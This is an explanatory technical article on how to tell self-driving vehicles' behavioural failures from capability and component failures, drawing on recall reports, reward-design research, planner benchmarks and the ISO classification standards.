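# Behavioural failures of self-driving vehicles: how to tell them from capability failures and classify them

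## What counts as a behavioural failure

A behavioural failure is unsafe driving by a self-driving vehicle that had the information and the physical means to drive acceptably. For example, the vehicle may have driven too fast for its limited view or too close to a cyclist, even though nothing on it had broken and its sensors and software were good enough for the situation. Investigators have to separate these failures from breakdowns and technical limits because each needs a different fix, and they can rarely tell which one occurred from the bare facts of a crash.

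A self-driving car is travelling along a residential street at the speed limit. A delivery van is stopped at the kerb ahead. The car's sensors detect the van in good time, and its software locates it correctly. The van hides a stretch of pavement from all the car's sensors, and someone could step into the road from there. The brakes work, nobody is following closely, and slowing down would delay the car by a few seconds. The car passes the van without slowing, a child steps out, and the car hits her.

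The same collision could have had other causes. If the brakes had delivered less force than specified, the cause would have been a component fault, in which a part or piece of code does not do what its specification requires. If every part had met its specification but the software had recognised the child half a second too late, the cause would have been a capability failure, in which nothing is broken but the system perceives, predicts or controls the vehicle less well than the situation requires. Many sources call this a "performance failure". The collision described was instead a behavioural failure, because a slower approach was available and the system had what it needed to select it, but kept its speed. Some crashes are mixed failures, with both a behavioural and a capability cause, as when a car approaches the van too fast and then also recognises the child late.

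The car had detected the van but not the child behind it. Missing the child was not a failing, since a human driver could not have seen through the van either. Still, the car had enough information to follow a rule as crude as "slow down beside parked vans", which needs only the van's position. Software that never works out which areas are hidden from it arguably lacks a capability, but this rule does not require that capability. The child matters less to the classification than she seems to. If the pavement had been empty, nobody would have reported the incident, but the car would have driven in exactly the same way.

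No single standard supplies all three names. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic malfunctions, covers component faults and assumes the intended function is safe, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the companion standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. The behavioural class is close to what Liu, Yan and colleagues call "behavioral safety" in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which is whether a vehicle reacts to and interacts with traffic safely when the system itself is sufficient and free of errors. In their example, a human driver cuts in aggressively and the automated vehicle detects the manoeuvre accurately. The question is then whether it brakes in time or changes lane without endangering anyone else. They also count lingering in another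 vehicle's blind spot as a behavioural safety problem. Their tests treat the vehicle as a black box, however, so a crash alone does not show that the system was free of errors, as their definition requires.

### How an automated driving system drives

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all of the driving, at least within set conditions. This definition follows J3016, the vocabulary standard of the engineering body SAE International, as quoted in a guide by the American standards institute ANSI (2018). *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), written for the robotaxi company Waymo, reproduces SAE's list of what driving includes: steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. Driving in this sense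 does not include choosing the destination.

Engineers have usually divided this work into four stages, which run in order and repeat many times a second. Perception turns the raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the scene, such as the positions of a van and a lane edge and the speed of a cyclist. Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds. Planning compares possible paths and speeds for the vehicle and selects one combination. Control converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. In the van example, perception worked correctly and control carried out the plan. Prediction had no visible pedestrian to work on, although some systems also account for people who might be out of sight. The decision to hold speed was made in the planning stage.

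A single "end-to-end" network, trained on large amounts of driving, can replace most or all of these stages and map sensor data directly to a path or to control commands. The definitions above still apply, but evidence is harder to get. With separate stages, an investigator can check the log to see whether the van was in the list of detected objects. An end-to-end network may not keep such a list. Liu and colleagues describe these models as black boxes whose failures can occur in routine driving as well as in rare situations. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) similarly reports that, among the eight driving systems it compares, the end-to-end ones had many more safety failures than the modular ones in test cases that were not among the most critical. A failure in an easy case suggests a behavioural failure, since the vehicle could have done better, but it doesn't show whether the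 network failed to detect the hazard or detected it and responded badly.

The driving policy is the part of the system that decides how the vehicle drives, given what it perceives. It can consist of written rules, cost functions (formulas that score each candidate path so that the lowest-scoring one can be chosen), a trained network, or a mixture. Some authors include the safety monitors that check the planner's output, while Favarò and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a policy of limiting speed where something blocks the view. A policy also has goals other than safety. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) sets out 21 driving behaviours and assesses each on safety, legal compliance, comfort and efficiency. Slowing beside every parked van improves safety but reduces efficiency, so even a policy that takes account of the pavement hidden behind a van may give it too little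 weight.

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive, including roads, weather and speeds. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026. The draft of the UN technical regulation required manufacturers to describe the ODD in some detail. The law firm Sidley lists geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other traffic the vehicle will meet. The ODD matters to classification because it defines the situations the developer has undertaken to handle. A parked van on a residential street is inside the ODD of any robotaxi service that covers such streets, so calling the scene unusual does not excuse the car's speed. If a vehicle has good evidence that it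 has left its ODD, for instance in thick fog, continuing to drive as before may itself be a behavioural failure.

Fallback is what the vehicle does when it cannot continue normally, such as stopping or pulling over. At SAE's Level 3, the system may hand the driving back to a person who must be ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the vehicle must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without a person's help (SAE International, 2016, an edition of J3016 since revised). Fallback is still driving, so a car that detects a sensor fault and stops in a live traffic lane, with an empty hard shoulder beside it, has had a component fault and perhaps a behavioural failure too.

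In remote assistance, staff answer the vehicle's questions or advise it from a distance without driving it. A later revision of J3016 defined remote assistance and remote driving separately, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Favarò and colleagues classify the work of Waymo's staff as remote assistance, because they can give information and direction while the ADS does all of the driving. The vehicle's policy may therefore still be at fault even after a human has answered. If an assistant wrongly confirms that a lane is clear, the investigator has to check whether the vehicle's own sensors had enough information to contradict the answer.

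### The precedent in research on human drivers

Traffic researchers faced the same problem with human drivers decades ago. Evans (2004), in *Driver behavior*, separates driver performance, "what the driver CAN do", from driver behaviour, "what the driver DOES do". Judging a speed and controlling the car at that speed are performance, while choosing the speed is behaviour. Evans had made the same distinction in an earlier book, in the chapter republished as Science Serving Society's *Driver Behavior* (1991). In *Driver performance*, Evans (2004) gives an example close to the parked van, in which a driver comes over the crest of a hill and finds an overturned truck blocking every lane. Whether the driver stops in time depends partly on reaction time and partly on the speed the driver chose for crossing a crest with no view beyond it.

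Evans thinks the distinction is central because ordinary driving is "self-paced". Drivers set the difficulty of their own task, and they can use extra skill to go faster or overtake in tighter gaps. The best-known evidence is a comparison of racing licence holders in Florida, New York and Texas with ordinary drivers of the same age and sex. The racing drivers had higher rates in all 12 comparisons, which covered crashes, speeding and other violations. They also drove more, but that explained only part of the gap. Evans concedes that the study does not show whether skill made these people bolder or whether bold people take up racing.

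Skill seems to reduce crashes when someone else sets the driver's task. Helsinki bus and streetcar drivers, who had schedules to keep, crashed less if they scored better on performance tests. A study of bus drivers in Calgary found the same, but one of British bus drivers found no statistically significant effect, according to Science Serving Society.

Behaviour can also change while skill stays put, and the American speed limit of 1974 came near to being an experiment on this. Congress imposed 55 mph nationwide to save fuel. Average speed on rural interstate highways fell from 63.4 to 57.6 mph, and deaths per kilometre driven fell by 34 per cent. Evans compares this with a rule fitted to Swedish data, in which the risk of a fatal crash varies with the fourth power of average speed:

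(57.6 / 63.4)⁴ ≈ 0.68

That predicts a fall of 32 per cent. A small part of the real decline was probably due to an existing trend. Still, a modest change in how fast American drivers chose to drive accounts for much of the reduction in deaths, as their skill did not improve by a third over one winter.

In *Errors and violations on the roads*, the psychologist James Reason and colleagues (1990) asked 520 drivers how often they committed various violations and mistakes. The answers fell into three statistical groups: violations, dangerous errors and mostly harmless lapses. Violations declined with age, but errors did not. The researchers concluded that errors come from how a person processes information, whereas violations need a social and motivational explanation, and that the two may need different remedies. In *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, Parker, Reason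 and colleagues (1995) surveyed more than 1,600 drivers and found that a self-reported tendency to commit violations predicted accident liability, while tendencies to errors or lapses did not. Both studies depend on what drivers were willing to admit.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Reason and his colleagues explained violations by the driver's motives, but a vehicle has none. A vehicle's "choice" means only the option its policy selected from those open to it. An option is open if it is physically possible given the speed, the road and the surrounding traffic, whether or not the software listed it as a candidate. An end-to-end network may have no such list, and a planner's omission of braking from its candidates should not excuse a failure to brake.

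The distinction between errors and violations also doesn't match the one between capability and behavioural failures. Parker and colleagues define a violation as a deliberate contravention of safe practice, and they class misjudgements as errors. The car that passed the van was within the speed limit and had no intentions. One might well call the same conduct a misjudgement in a human driver, but in the vehicle it is a behavioural failure. Evans's distinction applies better to vehicles because it does not depend on intention. The useful part of Reason's work is the advice to find out which kind of failure occurred before deciding what to fix.

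Vehicles are in one respect easier to study than people, because engineers can often replay the same street with the policy fixed and the sensor data changed, or with the data fixed and the policy changed. Researchers can't give a racing driver ordinary skills, keep the temperament the same and count the crashes again. Evans points out that laboratories and simulators can measure what drivers are able to do but not how they actually drive. However, a vehicle's behavioural failure can endanger more people than one impatient driver does on one route, because every car in a fleet that runs the same software will pass parked vans in much the same way.

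### Why a better sensor does not cure a bad policy

Suppose the developer attributes the collision to perception and fits a lidar with twice the range. The new lidar detects the van earlier and more sharply, but the van still hides the pavement behind it, and the policy selects the same speed as before in the same kind of scene.

The upgrade could even make things worse. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), another chapter of Evans's earlier book, opens with an old argument that better brakes do not in themselves make driving safer, because drivers learn how much sooner they can stop and then keep only the same relative margin as before. Later experience with antilock brakes partly supported this. They did well on test tracks, but Evans reports that they brought no overall gain in safety and were associated with a large increase in rollover risk.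 A machine does not start to take more risks by itself, but if its policy ties speed to the distance it can see ahead, a longer-range sensor will also raise its speed unless someone changes the policy.

The remedy for the van case is to limit speed where something blocks the view, which Favarò and colleagues give as an example of a behavioural measure. They note that one hazard may call for several kinds of measure. Driving more slowly can partly make up for a capability failure such as a weak sensor, because it leaves more time to react, but a stronger sensor does little to fix a driving policy that does not account for what the sensor cannot reach.

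How much accident risk depends on the policy is hard to measure on the road, but *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) estimates it roughly with a mathematical model. In the worst case it considers, the policy can fail in any hazardous state, at a rate of 10⁻⁵, and the probability of an accident exceeds 3 per cent after 9,100 hours of operation. This figure comes from a single model of intersections and would change with the model's assumptions. The model also treats the planner and its safety monitor as one unit, so the figure already accounts for any bad plans the monitor catches.

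## How a vehicle with working parts comes to drive unsafely

The car that hit the child beside the delivery van had sound parts and good enough sensors, so its speed resulted from how its developer had built the driving policy. Developers can go wrong in at least six ways. They can specify the unsafe behaviour outright, leave a situation without a rule, penalise collisions too lightly, train the policy on human habits, rely on other people to give way, or build software that picks a bad plan when it has a good one. One vehicle can have several of these causes at once. The list draws on a recall filing, press reports and research on planners, and no standard sets it out. The evidence is much better for some of the causes than for others.

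### The developer specified the behaviour

In October 2020, Tesla sent a software update to a limited group of customers testing its "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) Beta. The update added a "rolling stop" function, which let the car cross an all-way stop (a junction where every driver must stop) without halting. Tesla described the function in a filing to the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022).

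The function activated only when seven conditions were met. The driver had to have enabled it in the settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If all seven conditions were met, the car went through at 0.1 to 5.6 mph, and otherwise it stopped.

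The developers had clearly considered when a rolling stop is least dangerous, and many human drivers apply a looser version of the same test. But traffic law requires a full stop whatever the driver can see, and the company acknowledges in its filing that entering an intersection without one may increase the risk of a collision. Two of the conditions also depended on the car detecting everyone nearby, and a rolling stop removed the extra second or two that a full stop gives the software to detect a cyclist it has missed.

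Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to recall the software, 15 months after releasing it. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla estimated that 100 per cent of them had the defect, as expected when the defect is a design decision. It knew of no crashes or injuries. Tesla disabled the function with another update. FSD Beta needed a human supervisor, so it was not an ADS, but a developer could write the same function into a driverless car.

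### No rule covered the situation

A policy made of written rules covers only the situations its writers thought of. Such a policy might require the car to keep to the speed limit, leave a metre beside parked vehicles, and brake for any pedestrian in its path. The car in the van example could follow all three rules and still hit the child, because none of them deals with pavement that the car cannot see. Rules can also conflict, and the policy then needs another rule to decide which one takes priority.

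Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, described a conflict of this kind to the Wall Street Journal (Bindley, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025). Drivers are not supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they are not supposed to obstruct traffic either, and a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck cannot obey both rules. Ludwick said a human would cross the line and go around, and that Waymo's cars now do so too. One regular passenger recalled sitting in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while furniture was unloaded from it. Her story is consistent with the car lacking a rule for that situation, but doesn't prove it.

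This is a mild example of unsafe driving, since a car that waits mostly just delays people. The repair may be riskier than the gap. A car allowed to cross the line needs another rule for how much of the oncoming lane it must be able to see first, and Bindley's article does not mention one.

Cost functions can also have gaps. Knox, Allievi and colleagues point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) that an outcome left out of the scoring formula doesn't affect the score. If the formula rewards progress but omits the passengers' experience, the car may accelerate and brake harshly. Similarly, a formula with no term for hidden areas will give passing the van the same score as driving along an empty road.

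### The cost function put too low a price on collisions

Even a cost function that includes every relevant outcome can weigh them badly. Suppose a car has to pass 100 metres of parked cars. At 30 mph this takes about 7.5 seconds, and at 20 mph about 11.2, so the faster pass saves about 3.7 seconds. Suppose also that someone steps out in 1 of every 100,000 passes, and that only the fast car hits them. If the planner counts everything in seconds of delay and prices a collision at C seconds, the fast pass has the lower expected cost whenever

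C / 100,000 < 3.7, or C < 370,000 seconds (roughly).

That is a little over four days. A planner that treats hitting a person as equivalent to three days of delay will therefore drive past the parked cars at 30 mph every time, without making an arithmetic error. A fleet that makes a million such passes hits ten people and saves its passengers about 1,000 hours in total.

A collision penalty equal to 370,000 seconds of delay is low when converted into money. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all driving outcomes in a currency, and they cite the US Department of Transportation's "value of statistical life" ($11.6 million in 2020), which government agencies use to value small reductions in the risk of death. If an hour of delay costs $20 (an illustrative figure), 370,000 seconds cost about $2,000. At $11.6 million per death, passing slowly would be worth the delay even if only one in 5,000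 of these collisions were fatal.

The planner's choice depends on the probability of a collision as much as on the cost assigned to it. A planner that put the chance of someone stepping out at 1 in 100 million would take the fast pass unless a collision cost more than about $2 million. Underestimating the probability therefore produces the same driving as setting the cost too low, and an investigator who sees only the speed can't tell which happened.

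### Where the prices come from

Hardly anyone would write down $2,000 as the price of hitting a pedestrian, but developers set such prices indirectly. This is easiest to see in research on reinforcement learning, because researchers publish their numbers. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, usually in simulation, and a reward function scores the results. Training then changes the software's policy to increase the reward. The same mistakes can occur in a hand-built planner, because its cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed.

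Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, ten of them in detail. They compared an imaginary trip in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Anybody would prefer the car to stay parked, but seven of the nine reward functions they could calculate scores for scored the crash higher.

They also asked how much risk each function would tolerate before staying parked became the better option. The break-even point is the probability of arrival, p, at which

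value of staying parked = p × value of arriving + (1 − p) × value of crashing.

They used p to calculate a distance per crash and compared it with rough estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game and didn't need to meet road safety standards, but that exception doesn't apply to the other eight.

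Much of this probably came from tuning. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. Thirteen of the 19 papers also used "reward shaping", which means rewarding not only the outcomes that matter but also habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane. Those habits can be wrong in a particular case, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

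Developers have a good reason to set collision penalties low. The car crashes constantly at the start of training, and under a heavy penalty it may learn never to move. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that cars trained with rewards that only punished collisions barely moved, while richer rewards with large safety penalties produced driving that was comfortable but often too conservative. Developers then tend to reward speed. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first rewarded the car for every second it kept moving, found that it avoided collisions but became "too conservative", and added a reward for high speed. Knox and colleagues would rather start from a policy that can already drive, or raise the collision penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves.

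Low penalties have remained in use since their review. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision, and the trip continues after a crash. An agent that hits one car and then arrives scores 0.25 points more than one that never moves. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked scores zero, the break-even formula gives p = 15/40, so on these two numbers alone, setting off is worthwhile even with a 60 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian. The trained car may drive much more safely than this, because the reward has other terms and safe reinforcement learning usually limits risk separately, but the reward cannot be what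 makes it safe.

Some newer designs remove the incentive to speed. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in segments of 3.2 seconds. A segment scores −5 if the car collides or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, regardless of progress, and progress beyond what the speed limit allows earns nothing extra. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) divides progress by the agent's speed, so a fast agent gains nothing just from covering more ground. Reward shaping is still common, though. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for keeping a time gap to the car ahead and penalties for jittery steering and for being in the wrong lane.

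Benchmarks set prices too, since developers tune their planners to do well on them. NAVSIM is a widely used test that takes real recorded scenes and scores a planner's proposed path for the next four seconds. Its first version works as follows:

score = (no at-fault collision) × (stays on drivable area) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

A plan that causes a crash with another road user scores zero. The time-to-collision term covers near misses, and a plan fails it if the car would hit something within a second by keeping the same speed and heading. A near miss lowers the score as much as making no progress does. A comfortable plan scores 7/12 if it makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision check, or if it passes the check but makes no progress.

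Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowR2A*, measured what happens when a planner aims higher on this score. FlowR2A is an end-to-end planner that generates candidate paths to match a target score, and the researchers varied the target:

| Measure | Target 0.90 | Target 0.95 | Target 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 |
| Time to collision | 96.4 | 95.6 | 92.6 |
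| Progress | 75.9 | 85.1 | 88.4 |
| Overall score | 87.1 | 90.3 | 89.6 |

Both safety measures fall and progress rises with each step up. The overall score is best at 0.95, so a developer who tunes for the benchmark will end up with a less safe planner than a lower setting would have given. Li and colleagues explain that the plans with the highest rewards tend to lie at the edge of what the safety constraints allow, and a planner that seeks them sometimes violates those constraints.

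### The policy copied human habits

Many planners learn from recordings of human drivers. In imitation learning, training adjusts a neural network until the path it plans in each recorded scene is close to the one the human took. If most of the drivers passed parked vans without slowing, the network will too.

The recordings contain very little that could correct this. NAVSIM's training set has about 103,000 frames. Even if every frame showed a separate pass beside parked cars, only about one would show somebody stepping out, at the rate assumed earlier. Human drivers may know why they should slow down there, and may even do so near a school, but the network gets only their paths and speeds.

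Li and colleagues describe two well-known weaknesses of imitation. The network does not learn the consequences of its actions, and it can take shortcuts, such as predicting the next few seconds from the car's own motion instead of from the road. Their results on the second version of NAVSIM include a simple network that takes this shortcut, planning from the car's own status. It scored 93.1 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, against 98.9 for FlowR2A. In most of these scenes, then, a car can avoid such a collision by continuing much as before, so a planner can look competent without having learned why people brake. The simple network scored only 77.9 for staying on the drivable area.

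That version of NAVSIM also automatically passes the planner on any check that the human driver failed in the same scene. This is a reasonable way to avoid penalising failures that the scene made unavoidable. However, the rule also applies when the driver was careless, so a planner that copies the careless driving loses no points for it.

Evidence from the road is weaker. In February 2023, a year after Tesla disabled the rolling stop, it recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta. According to Fortune (2023), the problems included failing to stop completely and sometimes failing to follow speed limits. Imitation would explain why incomplete stops continued after Tesla disabled the function, but so would several other things, including late detection of the sign. A San Francisco resident told Bindley about a friend who had seen a Waymo slow down at an intersection without stopping. Waymo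 says it designs its cars to stop fully. If the friend was right, the car may have learned the habit from local drivers, but nobody outside the company can tell from the manoeuvre alone.

### The policy relied on others to give way

Drivers have to rely on one another to some degree, because a car that allowed for every possible violation would never cross a junction. A driving policy therefore has to assume something about what other people will do. It becomes unsafe when it relies on them to cooperate and leaves no margin in case they don't.

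Bindley's article describes two manoeuvres that look like this. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, which was safe only as long as the drivers on the crossing road held back. In the second, a Waymo began to accelerate just after a man on a crosswalk had cleared its front. It would have had little room if he had dropped something and turned round. Neither manoeuvre ended in a crash. What the software predicted is unknown, and its prediction may have been well founded in both cases.

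The way researchers score planners can encourage this reliance. NAVSIM counts a collision only if its rules put the planner at fault: running into something in front, hitting a stopped object, or colliding sideways while straddling lanes or off the drivable area. It also moves the other vehicles along their recorded paths, so they never react to the planner's car. The fault rule keeps planners from losing points for rear-end collisions that a real driver would have braked to avoid, but it also lets a car pull into a tight gap and be struck from behind without losing collision points. The time-to-collision check follows the same fault rules and skips a car that is standing still. A planner that stops in a live lane therefore loses points for progress and possibly comfort, but none for endangering the vehicles behind it.

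### The planner had a safe plan and picked a worse one

FlowR2A produces 60 candidate paths by default. A separate small network, the selector, estimates each path's scores for safety, progress and comfort, combines the estimates, and outputs the path with the highest total.

Li and colleagues report that the selector occasionally chooses an unsafe path even though most of the candidates are feasible. One of their four representative failures shows this. The other three are a collision with a vehicle that came into view partway through the plan and that perception missed, a path that followed the car ahead too closely, and a path that drifted over the edge of the drivable area. The missed vehicle is a capability failure. In the selector's case, the scene was not too hard for the planner, which had already produced mostly feasible paths from what it perceived, including a better one than the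 selector chose. The researchers consider the selector easier to improve than perception.

The selector helps on average. The candidate paths have a mean score of 89.4, while the chosen path averages about 93. But taking the highest of 60 estimates favours whichever path the selector overrates the most, and in some scenes that path will be dangerous. The selector also scores each moment separately, without using what it chose just before. FlowR2A scored 65.2 for consistency between successive frames, against 87.2 for Transfuser, an older planner with a lower overall score.

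A selector can also choose badly because of how its weights trade safety against progress. When Li and colleagues tripled the weight on time to collision, without any retraining, the score on that measure rose from 96.0 to 97.1 and progress fell from 90.1 to 88.0. The candidate paths had not changed, so safer ones had been available under the original weights but were not chosen. This fault needs a different repair from misjudging a path's risk. A planner may also register a hazard and never brake for it, in which case a list of candidates does not help.

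### Companies that chose faster driving

Since 2025 two companies have openly made their cars drive more assertively. One of them, Waymo, changed the standard behaviour of its robotaxis. Ludwick told Bindley that cars that are too passive become disruptive. He said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and had needed to in order to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. According to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), the robotaxis now hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake sooner.

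Tesla offers faster driving as a setting. In October 2025 it brought back a profile called "Mad Max", which first appeared in testing in 2018 and was withdrawn after a public outcry, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* quotes Tesla as promising "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than in its existing "Hurry" profile. Tesla promoted the profile as perfect for drivers who were running late, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025). CarExpert reported that the 2022 rolling stop was also part of a profile, "Assertive", which followed other cars more closely and changed lanes more often.

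Waymo's reason is the stronger of the two, because a hesitant car delays everyone behind it as well as its own passenger. If the earlier calculation includes five people waiting behind the car, passing the parked cars slowly causes a total delay of 22 seconds instead of 3.7, and the break-even price of a collision rises to about $12,000, which is still far too low. When a delivery truck blocks the lane for five minutes, going round it saves the same six people 1,800 seconds in total. If that manoeuvre also carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision, the break-even price is about $1 million, and going round starts to look reasonable. Smoother traffic may well justify passing a stopped truck, but it is a poor argument for driving faster past places where people could step out.

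It does not justify some of the driving people have seen. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, but said that the company designs its software to respect the rules of the road and that those rules can conflict. Passengers and bystanders disagree about the change. The passenger once stuck behind the furniture now takes Waymos downtown and thinks they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver. Another resident doesn't want to sit behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street, but doesn't entirely trust one to judge when skipping the stop would be safe. Futurism objects that the company is eroding the reputation for safety that the case for driverless cars depends on.

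The objections to Mad Max concern speeding. Shepardson (2025) reported that NHTSA asked Tesla for information after drivers posted on social media that the profile could exceed speed limits. The agency also told reporters that the person behind the wheel remains fully responsible for obeying traffic law. It was already investigating 2.9 million Teslas over 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to EVXL. Those reports came before the profile's return, so they are not evidence of its effects. Vice reports that Brett Schreiber, a lawyer whose firm won a wrongful-death case against Tesla, accuses the company of "deliberately programming cars to exceed speed limits". *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, lists the profile's return as a hazard that could plausibly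 lead to harm, because the press coverage reported no new injury.

Waymo told Bindley that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver, with 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers have. The crash figure is cumulative, and the cars drove many of those miles when they were known for their caution. To find out how the new driving style has affected safety, Waymo would have to compare crash rates on the same streets before and after the change.

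## Where existing classification schemes draw the line

Even when an analyst knows why a car drove badly, the published schemes put the same crash under different headings. They were written for different purposes, none of which is investigating a single crash. The ISO standards guide engineers who are designing a vehicle, Waymo's scheme organises the argument that its robotaxi service is safe enough, and a Singapore framework helps a government decide which vehicles to allow on its roads.

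Three events show where the schemes differ. In the van collision, everything worked and the car kept its speed. In the late-recognition case, the software identifies a pedestrian crossing in plain view too late for the car to stop. In the weak-brakes case, the car recognises her and brakes on time, but an electronic fault reduces the braking force.

### The two ISO standards

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which its companion standard, ISO 21448, describes as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems (ISO, 2022). The weak brakes fall under ISO 26262, as does a software bug that makes the code depart from its specification. If the developer had required the car to slow beside parked vans and a programming error had disabled that rule, the van collision would also fall under ISO 26262, although a bystander would have seen the same driving.

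ISO 21448 attributes hazards that arise without a malfunction to two kinds of "functional insufficiency". An insufficiency of specification is a "specification, possibly incomplete, contributing to either a hazardous behaviour" or a failure to guard against foreseeable misuse. A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability" with the same effects. ISO's example of the first is an adaptive cruise control that lets the car get too close to the vehicle in front because the following distance is incompletely specified. Its examples of the second are limits on computing power, sensor range and actuation.

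An insufficiency of either kind causes harm only when a specific circumstance in the scenario, called a "triggering condition", activates it. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway. The triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the perception software.

Under these definitions, the late recognition is a performance insufficiency. The van collision is an insufficiency of specification if nobody specified what the car should do about pavement it cannot see. Tesla's rolling stop is also an insufficiency of specification, although it was deliberate, because the definition includes insufficiencies the developer knows about.

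ISO 21448, which engineers often associate with sensors, also covers decision-making. It lists "unexpected behaviour due to decision making algorithm" among the causes of hazardous behaviour in a fault-free system, and has separate clauses on finding insufficiencies in planning algorithms and on verifying those algorithms. But it has no separate category for bad decisions, so an analyst has to classify a planner's bad choice under one of the same two headings used for a sensor's short range.

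The border between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, meaning faults built into the design, but separates the two because they need different measures. Engineers applying ISO 21448 have to ask whether the intended function is safe, which ISO 26262 assumes. Both standards cover some causes, such as foreseeable misuse by the user. A separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers malicious attacks.

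### Bad specifications and bad choices

"Insufficiency of specification" is close in meaning to "behavioural failure". Several of the causes described earlier, including the rolling stop and the missing rule for a blocked lane, are defects in the developer's specification. ISO also includes requirements that engineers derive from the main specification, so a cost function that gives too little weight to collisions arguably qualifies too.

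But a vehicle can have a behavioural failure under a sound specification. Suppose the developer requires the car to pass any obstruction slowly enough to stop for someone stepping out from behind it, and trains a neural network to drive that way. The network slows beside nearly every van but keeps its speed beside one with a ladder on the roof, even though its input shows the van clearly. The requirement was right, and no part has broken, since the network is running as trained. An analyst using ISO 21448 would probably call this a performance insufficiency, the same classification as the short-range sensor. It is still a behavioural failure, because the car had the information and could have braked. FlowR2A provides a similar, real example, as its selector occasionally picks an unsafe path when the planner has already produced a better one.

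A bad specification can also cause a capability failure. In ISO's example, the specification omits an uncommon road sign, so the system cannot process the sign. The car fails to follow the sign because it cannot recognise it, so a stricter policy on obeying signs would make no difference.

Confusing the two terms leads to the wrong repair. Analysts who treat every insufficiency of specification as behavioural will send the road sign problem to the planning team. Others, who treat every behavioural failure as a specification problem, will rewrite a correct requirement while the network continues to ignore vans with ladders.

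### Behavioural safety as a class of its own

Two groups of researchers give behaviour its own class. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) proposes a procedure to help Singapore's Land Transport Authority approve vehicles for public roads. It treats behavioural safety as a third type of safety, alongside functional safety and SOTIF. In its account, functional safety concerns malfunctioning components inside the vehicle, while SOTIF also covers external problems, such as false radar echoes and sunlight blinding a camera. Behavioural safety concerns how the vehicle behaves "as intentionally programmed by the developer" when every component works as intended, for example whether it follows the traffic rules.

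This scheme classes the weak brakes under functional safety, the late recognition under SOTIF and the van under behavioural safety. The division also helps the assessors organise their work. They judge functional safety largely from the developer's documents, and behaviour by running the vehicle through traffic scenarios, first in simulation and then physically.

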